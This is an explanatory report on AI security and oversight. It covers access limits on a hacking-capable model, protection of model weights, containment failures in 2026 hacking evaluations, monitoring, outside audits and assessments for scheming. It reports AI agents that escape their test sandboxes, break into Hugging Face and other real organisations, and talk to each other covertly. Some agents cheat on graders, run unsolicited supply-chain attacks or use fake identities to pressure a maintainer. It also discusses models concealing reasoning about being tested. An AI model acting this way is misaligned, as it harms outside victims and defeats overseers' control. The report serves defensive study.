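OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September but kept its strongest hacking functions from most users. The standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing a sample attack to prove that a flaw is real, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers got these functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

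The company restricts access this way because attackers and defenders need much the same ability. A hospital's security team may have to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will pay to repair it, and an attacker can use the same demonstration to break in. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could even interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

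The arrangement depends on knowing who the users are. OpenAI lists identity checks, limits on use and measures to keep banned users from returning, and suggests testing these safeguards by having people try to create accounts undetected. Each approved defender is also a new target, because an attacker who steals their login gets the stronger version of Astra. The developer can cancel a stolen login, but not a stolen copy of the weights.

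The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's automated anti-hacking filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other systems rely on. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the targets were outside its assignment. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to a September report in The Next Web. The test ran entirely in simulation, so Astra did not harm any real system.

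The figures do not measure how often the released version would do this, because that version has filters and monitors. They also combine willingness with ability, so GPT-5.6 Sol might have attempted such attacks just as often and failed more of them. Still, the result contrasts sharply with OpenAI's own test, in which Astra never went after the tempting targets around its task. AISI's test is useful for security planning because the filters were off, as they would be on a stolen copy. Its results also suggest that developers should not rely on Astra's good behaviour to protect their internal systems.

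### What a security review needs besides a score

A capability score indicates how much damage someone could do with a stolen model, but not how easily they could steal it. The chair of the safety committee in the hacking case therefore needs evidence about the company's security to decide whether the weights are safe enough for training to continue.

That evidence starts with a threat model, which describes who might want the weights and how they could get them. A model that helps novices make biological weapons might attract terrorists. A model that speeds up AI research is probably more valuable to rival companies and governments, which have the computing power to exploit it. Two models equally far past their thresholds could therefore need different protection. The threat model should also include the AI model itself if it could attack the company's systems.

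The chair also needs an inventory of every copy of the weights and of every person or program that can read them. RAND advises developers to consider training, research, internal use, public services and any copies that run on customers' premises. It also considers it critical to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this. Suppose only 20 people can access the main server, but an engineer left a copy on an older test machine that 60 people can use. An attacker will go for the test machine, and the main server's excellent security won't protect that copy.

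The inventory should also cover protections and where each one is switched on, because a company that hasn't checked this can suffer an incident that one of its own safeguards was built to stop. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI tested its safeguards in retrospect and concluded that those on its public products would have prevented the attack. But OpenAI's monitoring at the time did not cover every research job that used tools.

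Attack tests show whether the protections work. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the designs and code, so that the test also covers what a malicious employee could do. If two consultants fail to reach the weights in a week, that is weak evidence that a criminal group would fail in six months. The company also can't treat each of the consultants' attempts as an independent trial, because the same two people will tend to overlook the same weaknesses.

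OpenAI suggests using "canary evaluations" to guard against attacks by the model itself. Testers give the model a simplified version of the company's defences, with flaws that are easier to exploit. If the model cannot break the simplified version, it probably cannot break the real one. If it does break the simplified version, the company gets a warning before the real defences fail. The method works only if the simplified version is easier to break in every way that matters, and a model may find a flaw in the real system that the simplified one lacks.

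When a test finds a security flaw, the chair should ask for proof that engineers have fixed it, not just a note saying so. The testers should repeat the original attack, try variations of it and look for the same mistake elsewhere. OpenAI already does something similar for misuse by testing new models against the jailbreaks that worked on earlier ones. In the hacking case, eleven people kept their access to the weights for three weeks after they should have lost it. A current list of permissions would have shown this on the first day.

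### Why forecasts have to trigger the work

A model can gain a dangerous ability between two checkpoints, but security takes months or years to build. OpenAI concluded after a few days of testing that Astra might be Critical. Eleven days after it announced this, many Astra jobs were still waiting for upgraded systems, even though the upgrades were mostly to software and networks, which are relatively quick to change.

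The highest security levels take much longer to reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first version appeared in March 2026, aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Its 43 controls focus on buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to start on these now. Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5. In 2024, RAND already thought that developers might need to start investing immediately and to spend far more than they were on course to.

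A test alone cannot trigger such work in time, because the safety margin has to cover how much models improve while the work is under way. Suppose, as before, that the length of tasks a model can complete doubles every four months, and that real danger begins at 40-hour tasks. If a security upgrade takes 12 months, task length will grow by a factor of 2^3, or 8, before the upgrade is ready, so the company has to start when its model can complete 5-hour tasks. A two-year upgrade allows for growth by a factor of 64, so work has to start when the model can complete tasks of only about 38 minutes. A model at that level is far from dangerous, so an evaluation of its current abilities would give no reason to act.

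Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even if no formal decision has been made. It did this for biology in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level. OpenAI went further in *Strengthening cyber resilience*, announcing that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. This removes the need to predict which model will cross the threshold, but it helps only if the company has already defined the standard it must meet. OpenAI was still writing its standard for Critical when Astra arrived.

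Forecasts can be badly wrong, so a developer should plan for the early end of the range. Suppose forecasters expect the dangerous ability in 10 to 20 months and the security upgrade takes 12. Even if the developer starts today, it may finish two months late, so it needs to decide in advance what it will do in that case. It could stop the training run before the model reaches the threshold, or keep the new checkpoint encrypted and unused until the upgrade is finished. If the ability arrives later than expected, the developer will have paid early for defences it would probably have needed anyway.

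Some controls, however, slow research by limiting how many researchers can access the model. A sensible plan would therefore use forecasts to decide when to start the slowest tasks, such as ordering hardware, building secure facilities and hiring security staff. The company could design and test the stricter access rules at the same time, then enforce them when evaluations show the model nearing the threshold.

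## How can dangerous capabilities be tested safely?

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is risky because testers have to remove many of its protections to see its full ability. To measure how well it can hack, they switch off the filters that would block the task, give it hacking tools and plenty of computing time, and build targets that look like real companies. If the model reaches a real company, few of the usual safeguards remain to stop it.

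OpenAI measured this effect after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which agents took a hacking test with the instructions and software of the company's commercial coding product. These agents attacked systems outside the test less than one hundredth as often as agents in the usual test setup. Testing every model this way would be much safer, but it would reveal little about what someone who stole the model's weights could do with them.

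In several tests in 2026, models acted against real people and organisations. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) warns against treating these incidents as repeats of the same escape, because containment failed in different ways.

| Test | Internet access | Who was affected | How the testers found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests, July | Blocked, but agents got past the block | Hugging Face and users of two other services | A security alert, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
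| Anthropic's models in tests by Irregular, a contractor, from April | On by mistake | Three organisations | A review of old test records |
| OpenAI's and Meta's models in Irregular's tests | On by mistake | Outside organisations, including the owner of a real website | Investigations after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Tests by the UK's AISI, 25 to 28 July | On by design | Open-source developers and GitHub users | A security alert during the tests |

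### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never intended to release when agents got onto the internet and searched for answers to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face because they expected to find answers there. They ran code on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took passwords and some internal data. They also misused an account at a storage service and a customer's application running on Modal, a cloud computing company.

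KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own. When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had told the police but did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, changed its passwords and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

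OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. Engineers closed the weaknesses they knew about, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company both missed warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders handling the July alert did not know that agents had been exchanging messages, or why that mattered.

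The design of the test contributed to the break-in. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that should have been working separately found a way to communicate, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents that worked on a task for longer were also more likely to join the discussions.

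The test also failed as a measurement. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 25 July it had locked away the research model's weights and stopped all training and use of the model. METR and Redwood Research reviewed the agents' behaviour separately, and the pauses in reinforcement learning followed.

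### Tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A random sample of 10,000 runs would have had a 64% chance of missing all six.

The runs affected three organisations. At one, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model then stole and used that company's login details. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a third company's application.

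Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular left the test machines online. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is persuasive for the research model, which stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but less so for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the system was real and continued anyway. Anthropic also accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it should have, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

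Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem mainly to one scenario, in which a model helps a dishonest employee get into a company's database. Irregular had invented a company name without realising that it matched a real website. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a few the model attacked the real site. A case involving a Google model became public after Irregular published this account.

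### AISI's tests with open internet access

Some of AISI's runs went wrong even though the network was set up as planned. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' anti-hacking filters. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

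In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had not seen a clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

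Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, but these figures are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. Some agents left accounts and files online that later agents found and reused. For instance, OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public.

### Keeping the test closed

The simplest protection is to run tests without live internet access unless testers can justify it. AISI has adopted this rule and is adding controls that let agents reach only the parts of the network they need. OpenAI now bars high-risk jobs from the live internet and provides stored copies of web material when a task requires it.

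Testers also have to check that the isolation works, since Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly thought they had a closed network. Before each series of runs, testers can try to reach the internet from inside the test machine. They should recheck every fictional company name, because someone may have registered a matching website since the last test. OpenAI uses two separate layers of network controls so that a model looking for weaknesses cannot get out through a single flaw. Tests also need to be isolated from one another, because otherwise one agent's discovery can help hundreds of others.

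Better instructions would prevent some incidents. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. AISI's prompt identified the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. Some of its prompts wrongly led agents to think the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI now plans to check that each task can be solved as intended. However, some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed, so instructions cannot replace containment.

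### Monitoring and stopping a test

Hacking tests are hard to monitor because the model is supposed to attack things. Irregular found that most existing monitoring tools flag permitted attacks as well as forbidden ones. Forbidden attacks occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Isolating a test makes it easier to monitor, because any outside connection is then a reason for alarm. If the test allows internet access, the monitor has to judge each connection separately.

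Someone also has to stop the test when an alert comes in. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert on 28 July, although the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had enough information to link an alert to a particular test, but they let the test continue. A clear rule that a test stops until someone has explained the alert would have removed that choice.

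The rule should also cover when testing can restart. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July after repairing the weaknesses it had found, but without understanding what the agents had been doing. It would be safer to restart only once staff can explain the agents' behaviour and a new attempt to escape the repaired environment has failed.

Few people should be able to run a model without its filters. During its incident, AISI disabled internal access to the most capable models, and OpenAI removed copies of its research model from their original locations. A developer could go further and grant access for one test at a time, with an expiry date, so that a contractor does not still have access to an unrestricted model months later.

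### Responsibility between developer and contractor

Anthropic and Irregular both worked on the same test, and neither noticed that it was connected to the internet. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes as if they were its own responsibility. That is a good attitude, but a written agreement would be more reliable. OpenAI plans to settle the scope of a test, internet access, lowered safeguards, isolation, how passwords are handled, monitoring and the conditions for stopping. Irregular also wants to document each setup with its customers.

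The agreement should name one person who checks the network and one who can stop the test. In the hypothetical hacking case, the developer might check that the contractor's network is isolated before sending the model, and the contractor might watch the test runs. Either could stop the runs without asking the other.

It should also set a deadline for telling those affected, because they may not know about the incident. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July and sent notifications on 27 July. AISI detected its incident on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI about the OpenAI model's role until 3 August. Victims need to know early enough to change stolen passwords and preserve their records. EDRM asks organisations whether their logs would still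 exist when they needed to reconstruct such an attack.

### Replaying the July records

OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. To see whether its new monitoring system would have helped, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI believes this would have given staff time to intervene before the agents accessed outside services.

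The replay shows that the system can recognise this incident, but this is weak evidence that it would catch a new one. While investigating the incident, OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI made the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

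A replay also leaves out the people who would have received the alert. Thirty hours would give them plenty of time to stop the test, but that is of little use if they decide they don't need to, as the staff did in June.

The September incident, when a model in training reached the internet, is better evidence because it was new. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, Business Today reports. A more thorough reviewer also examines a random 5% of the activity that the first detectors classify as harmless, which is a partial check on what the monitors miss. If the detectors missed the same behaviour 20 times, the reviewer would have a 64% chance of seeing it at least once, but only a 5% chance of seeing an escape that happened once.

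A fairer test would use incidents the monitor's builders had never seen. Anthropic and AISI have records of real misbehaviour in different environments, and an outside evaluator could run OpenAI's monitor on them without showing the records to OpenAI first. The evaluator could also stage new escapes and measure how long staff take to stop the model.

### The cost in evidence

Closed tests, which block internet access, are less realistic because attackers use the internet. Irregular argues that such tests can miss the threat they are meant to measure. In the hacking case, a checkpoint that can download tools takes over 9 of 20 simulated networks. If it took over only 4 without those tools, it would fall below the threshold of 5 and training would continue.

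Testers can make the test more realistic by copying useful tools and web pages into it beforehand, but they have to guess what the model will need. Every service that supplies those files also gives the model something else to attack. The developer can lower the threshold to allow for any remaining lack of realism. It could also test the unrestricted model in a closed network and separately test a version with its filters on under more realistic conditions. The comparison would be imperfect, but neither test would give a fully unrestricted model access to the open internet.

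Careful preparation also takes time that evaluators often lack. Irregular usually has to run thousands of simulations or more and deliver the results in 48 to 72 hours. Evaluators will find it difficult to check the network, the names and the tasks before each series unless developers give them more time.

Stopping the tests altogether leaves a bigger gap. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and its August security update described a halt to external ones. Irregular paused its affected tests, AISI stopped its related runs and OpenAI kept ExploitGym disabled. Several demanding hacking tests were therefore unavailable in early August, around the time OpenAI had to judge whether Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

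Anthropic was right to suspend its tests, since it did not yet know how many runs had reached real systems. But if a developer keeps training while its tests are suspended, a model can cross a threshold without anyone measuring it. A developer that must rule out danger can shorten the wait by keeping simpler closed tests ready. These would at least show whether a new checkpoint is much stronger than the last.

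## What does an outside audit of evaluations check?

An outside audit checks whether a developer's claims about its evaluations are true and whether the developer acted on the results as it promised. An auditor therefore needs to see the developer's records and speak to its staff, as well as test the model. Most outside assessment of AI has been narrower. Typically, an organisation tests a new model for a few days or weeks before release, and the developer mentions the results in its own report.

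### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Outsiders could do three jobs in the hacking case. An evaluator could run a new hacking test on the checkpoint. A reviewer could examine the developer's test and decide whether 9 successes out of 20 support the developer's conclusion. An auditor could check whether the developer then did what its policy required.

| Job | Criteria | Evidence | Possible conclusion |
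|---|---|---|---|
| Running a test | The rule for counting a success | The evaluator's own test runs | The model took over 8 of our 20 networks |
| Reviewing the developer's test | Good testing practice, such as full elicitation | The developer's methods, logs and raw results | The model had too few attempts, so the score is probably too low |
| Auditing the organisation | The company's policy, an industry standard or a law | Dated decisions, access records, interviews | Training stopped on time, but eleven people kept access to the weights |

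Passing one of these checks doesn't mean a company will pass the others. It can follow its policy exactly but rely on a useless test, or run an excellent test and ignore the result.

Outside reviews of developers' own risk assessments are fairly new. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples. METR examined the methods, test results and safeguards behind Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. OpenAI let outside experts criticise drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it later published. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) gives three reasons for a developer to bring in outsiders: to confirm its results, add an independent method and supply extra expertise. These reasons mainly concern testing and review, and don't include checking whether the company kept its promises.

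The terminology is not settled. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses "compliance review" for what the table calls an audit, because companies would undergo it voluntarily. The paper also distinguishes compliance with a policy from the policy's adequacy. A company could comply fully with a policy that sets its hacking threshold far too high, and only an adequacy review would find the fault.

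An auditor can check compliance by turning each promise into a set of controls and looking for evidence of each. Suppose the policy promises to "restrict access to the weights" once a model crosses the threshold. The auditor might check three controls: no more than 20 people have access, staff remove anyone else's access within a day, and two people approve every copy. Interviews help because, as Homewood and colleagues point out, employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior managers, although others may censor themselves. The company can also decide in advance that certain work must wait if the auditor finds a failure in a key area.

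### The scope of a full audit

Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harms that emerge from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

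They want auditors to look at the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest, which they call an abstraction error. For instance, an auditor might test the public version of a model while staff use a version with fewer restrictions. The developer might relax a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation might do the same harmful work when someone splits it into small, innocent-looking tasks. Or the public service might be well protected while the servers that store the weights are not.

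An auditor therefore has to examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of computing use can reveal an undisclosed training run. Knowing who wrote a document, and what they stood to gain from it, helps the auditor judge how much to trust it.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor's access limits what she can honestly claim. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this limit explicit.

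At AAL-1, or limited assurance, the auditor tests several versions of one system through a programming interface. She can read the model's chain of thought, switch off the filters that block requests, and see a small number of internal documents. She might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. She takes most of the company's statements on trust, so she could easily miss a difference between its documents and what its staff do.

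AAL-2, or moderate assurance, adds samples of training and test logs, records of computing use and of decisions, and interviews with staff from several teams. The auditor repeats some of the developer's tests and checks that the model she examined is the one customers use. She can then claim that the results are reliable and that the company followed its release rules in this case. She would probably catch carelessness and selective reporting in the areas she sampled, but not a secret training run outside those areas.

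An auditor at AAL-3 (high assurance) stays for years and may examine any system, process or decision, as well as the model weights and all the training data. Automated monitoring of the company's computers lets her claim that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. She could still be wrong if the company tampered with the monitoring.

AAL-4, or very high assurance, is for cases where auditors must assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. Several independent teams use logs that reveal tampering, take sample chips apart and make unannounced visits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety.

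| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | Feasible when, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

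The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at AAL-1.

The level indicates how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a company's protections are poor. The scheme's main benefit is that a company could no longer present three weeks of testing as a thorough inspection. The scheme has yet to be proven in practice, and Brundage and colleagues want researchers to measure whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

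### One claim at the lowest and highest levels

Suppose the developer in the hacking case trains another model for 20 weeks, tests a checkpoint every two weeks, and claims that no checkpoint crossed the threshold of 5 networks. For this claim to be true, the ten tested checkpoints must be the only ones that matter, staff must have tested them properly, and the developer must have reported every result.

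At AAL-1, the auditor might get access to three of the ten checkpoints. She runs her own hacking test on them, reads the developer's results for the other seven, and receives a written statement that the list is complete. If one of the ten had crossed the threshold, a random sample of three would have only a 30% chance of including it. If the developer chose the three, her sample would be even weaker evidence. She can say that three checkpoints scored below the threshold in her test and that she saw nothing to contradict the developer's account of the rest.

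At AAL-4, the auditors first check whether the logs account for all the work the company's chips could have done. Suppose the chips could have done 100 million hours of work during those 20 weeks, and the logs account for 97 million. The missing 3 million hours are too few for a complete training run that needs 40 million, but enough for an extra round of RL that needs 2 million, so the auditors have to find out what happened in them. The logs also contain a digital fingerprint of every saved checkpoint, which shows whether anyone has swapped or deleted one. Separate teams then test all the checkpoints. The auditors can claim that no significant training went unlogged and that every checkpoint stayed below the threshold in the tests, even if the company was trying to cheat.

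Both claims depend on the quality of the hacking test. More access helps testers bring out a model's full ability but does not guarantee that they will succeed. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and still could not produce a time horizon it trusted. Even an AAL-4 audit might prove only that a company was honest but relied on a poor test.

### Training-run assessments

Apollo Research gives another reason for outsiders to look at checkpoints. It worries about scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them. A finished model might scheme well enough to pass every test. Apollo therefore proposes training-run assessments, in which outsiders study how the developer trained the model after pre-training. There are three types, and each exposes different secrets.

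In a checkpoint test, assessors examine unfinished versions of the model, called checkpoints, for warning signs such as a desire for power or good behaviour meant only to get through training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests on the assessors' behalf or let them question the checkpoints directly, which is more useful because they can follow up on anything odd. Assessors need to read large amounts of the model's reasoning, which a competitor could use to train an imitation. The competitor would need that reasoning in bulk, so the developer can protect it by keeping the work on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves.

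Data inspections reveal more and are harder to protect. Assessors examine the training examples, the RL tasks and scoring, and the model's own attempts at those tasks. To understand the attempts, they have to know how the training algorithm works. Limits on outgoing data cannot protect that knowledge, so the developer has to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Alternatively, assessors could send instructions for an automated search and get back only the scores, though they would probably need to see some raw data to improve the search.

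In a process review, assessors read the developer's record of the repairs it made during training and its reasons for them. Apollo expects secrecy to be much less of an obstacle here than in a data inspection, because the developer can black out sensitive details.

### Can a finished model hide what a checkpoint showed?

Apollo's argument has two steps. In the first, a model that begins to game its training has to work out how, so it writes down some of its reasoning and makes mistakes that people can see. In the second, further training removes these signs by making the model more careful and its reasoning harder to read. Each time the model misbehaves and loses reward, it learns more about when its developers are watching. Training that favours short reasoning encourages it to stop writing out a strategy it has already learned. Repeatedly training away alarming reasoning can have the same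 effect.

The evidence partly fits this account. OpenAI's o3 wrote more about being tested as its capability training went on, so at least some reasoning about oversight is visible during that training. In the test involving falsified safety logs, such reasoning had almost disappeared by release, so testing only the released model would have missed how common it had been. Apollo also found that, in its tests of covert behaviour, GPT-5.6 wrote about being tested less often than GPT-5.5 did, perhaps because the newer model recognised the tests so easily that it didn't need to write about them.

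None of this shows that a model went on scheming in secret. Misaligned actions in the log test almost disappeared too, as they would if alignment training had succeeded. Better models also don't always write less about being tested, since Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI replayed past coding tasks. Nobody has yet seen a model develop this kind of scheming in ordinary training, so nobody can check whether the method would catch it. If a model learned to scheme in pre-training, which Apollo considers unlikely, checkpoint tests would probably miss it.

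Apollo's proposal presents both steps as uncertain and puts the chance that both are right at somewhat above 50%. Apollo also plans to offer these assessments, so it has an interest in the argument. Even so, the case for checkpoint tests is good, because assessors can run them while training continues and need not delay the release. Data inspections could also uncover problems other than scheming. For example, if a developer secretly trained a model to perform badly on AI research unless the user enters a password, testers would struggle to guess the password, but it would have to appear in the training data.

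Apollo accepts that many faults can be found without assessing the training run. If an early checkpoint often used slurs and the finished model does not, the earlier behavior hardly matters, because testers can check the finished model directly. A training-run assessment is worthwhile when a fault is hard to find in the finished model but easier to find during training.

### Grading the published frameworks

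An outsider with no access can still grade what companies promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Each criterion was scored from 0% to 100%, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers made the initial assessments and two others checked them for consistency.

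Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated the score a company would get by copying the best existing commitment on every criterion. It was 54%, three times the median, which suggests that companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

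Few companies commit to a testing schedule. Anthropic scored 100% on this criterion because it tied its evaluations to fixed periods and to increases in training computation. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for promising to evaluate every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less. METR had counted nine policies that address the timing and frequency of evaluations, so several companies evidently discuss the schedule without committing to much. An auditor cannot show that a company tested too rarely if the company never promised how often it would test.

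Stelling and colleagues say that a grade cannot show what a company does. A company scores well if it makes detailed promises and breaks them, and badly if its document is short, even when its private practices are excellent. They note, for example, that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The grades also show little about quality, because a company can earn a good score for defining a threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model.

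The choice of criteria also affects the ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it looked at more than the frameworks. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for a May 2025 policy that the company has since replaced.

### Who chooses, pays and publishes

Developers currently choose their assessors and largely set the terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power".

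Money is one source of pressure on auditors. AI assessment organisations generally rely on a mix of donations and payments from developers. Paying the same fee whatever the result removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. In other industries, an auditor's independence typically comes into question when a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay below 15%, which is difficult with so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay instead. There is little evidence about how well these options work, so they do not recommend one.

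Refusing payment does not remove all of the pressure. METR has disclosed that it depends on developers for access to unreleased models and free use of their products, and that this encourages it to stay on good terms with them. Other business can also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic's first evaluators with employee-like access come from Accenture, a consulting firm that also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses. NPR reported that the companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict. Graders can also have ties to the companies they grade. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third in their ranking.

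Control over publication may matter as much as payment. None of the twelve frameworks promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference or suppression. Confidential contracts usually govern what evaluators may publish, so readers often cannot tell what a report leaves out. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a company correct factual errors and reply to the findings, but not rewrite the conclusions. The board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. METR has tried something similar by reading the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and stating publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

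### The shortage of qualified auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK's AISI reported more than 100 technical staff. If an AAL-2 audit took ten specialists six months, auditing the twelve companies in the framework study once a year would require 60 person-years, a fifth of a workforce of 300. The same people also have to test new models and develop better methods.

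Many experts work for the developers or own shares in them. Strict independence rules would exclude these experts, but loose rules would undermine trust in the audits. Brundage and colleagues propose barring the lead auditor from owning shares in the company, while letting specialists with such ties do limited technical work if they disclose those ties. They also see university researchers as a large untapped source of auditors.

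Shared methods should help new evaluators do competent work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has produced its first guidance on best practice for third-party evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. UK AISI expects that agreeing on methods will make different evaluations easier to compare.

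Auditing a developer also takes skills that evaluators may lack. An AI evaluator may never have checked, for example, whether a company removed people's access on time. An accountant knows how to trace a decision through a company's records but may not notice, as an evaluator would, that a hacking test gave the model too few attempts. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing one of the four largest accounting firms with an evaluation organisation. This seems the most practical arrangement for now, as long as one lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole conclusion. Otherwise, each firm could do its part well while nobody checks whether the test result led to the action the company had promised.

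## What can assessors working inside a company find out?

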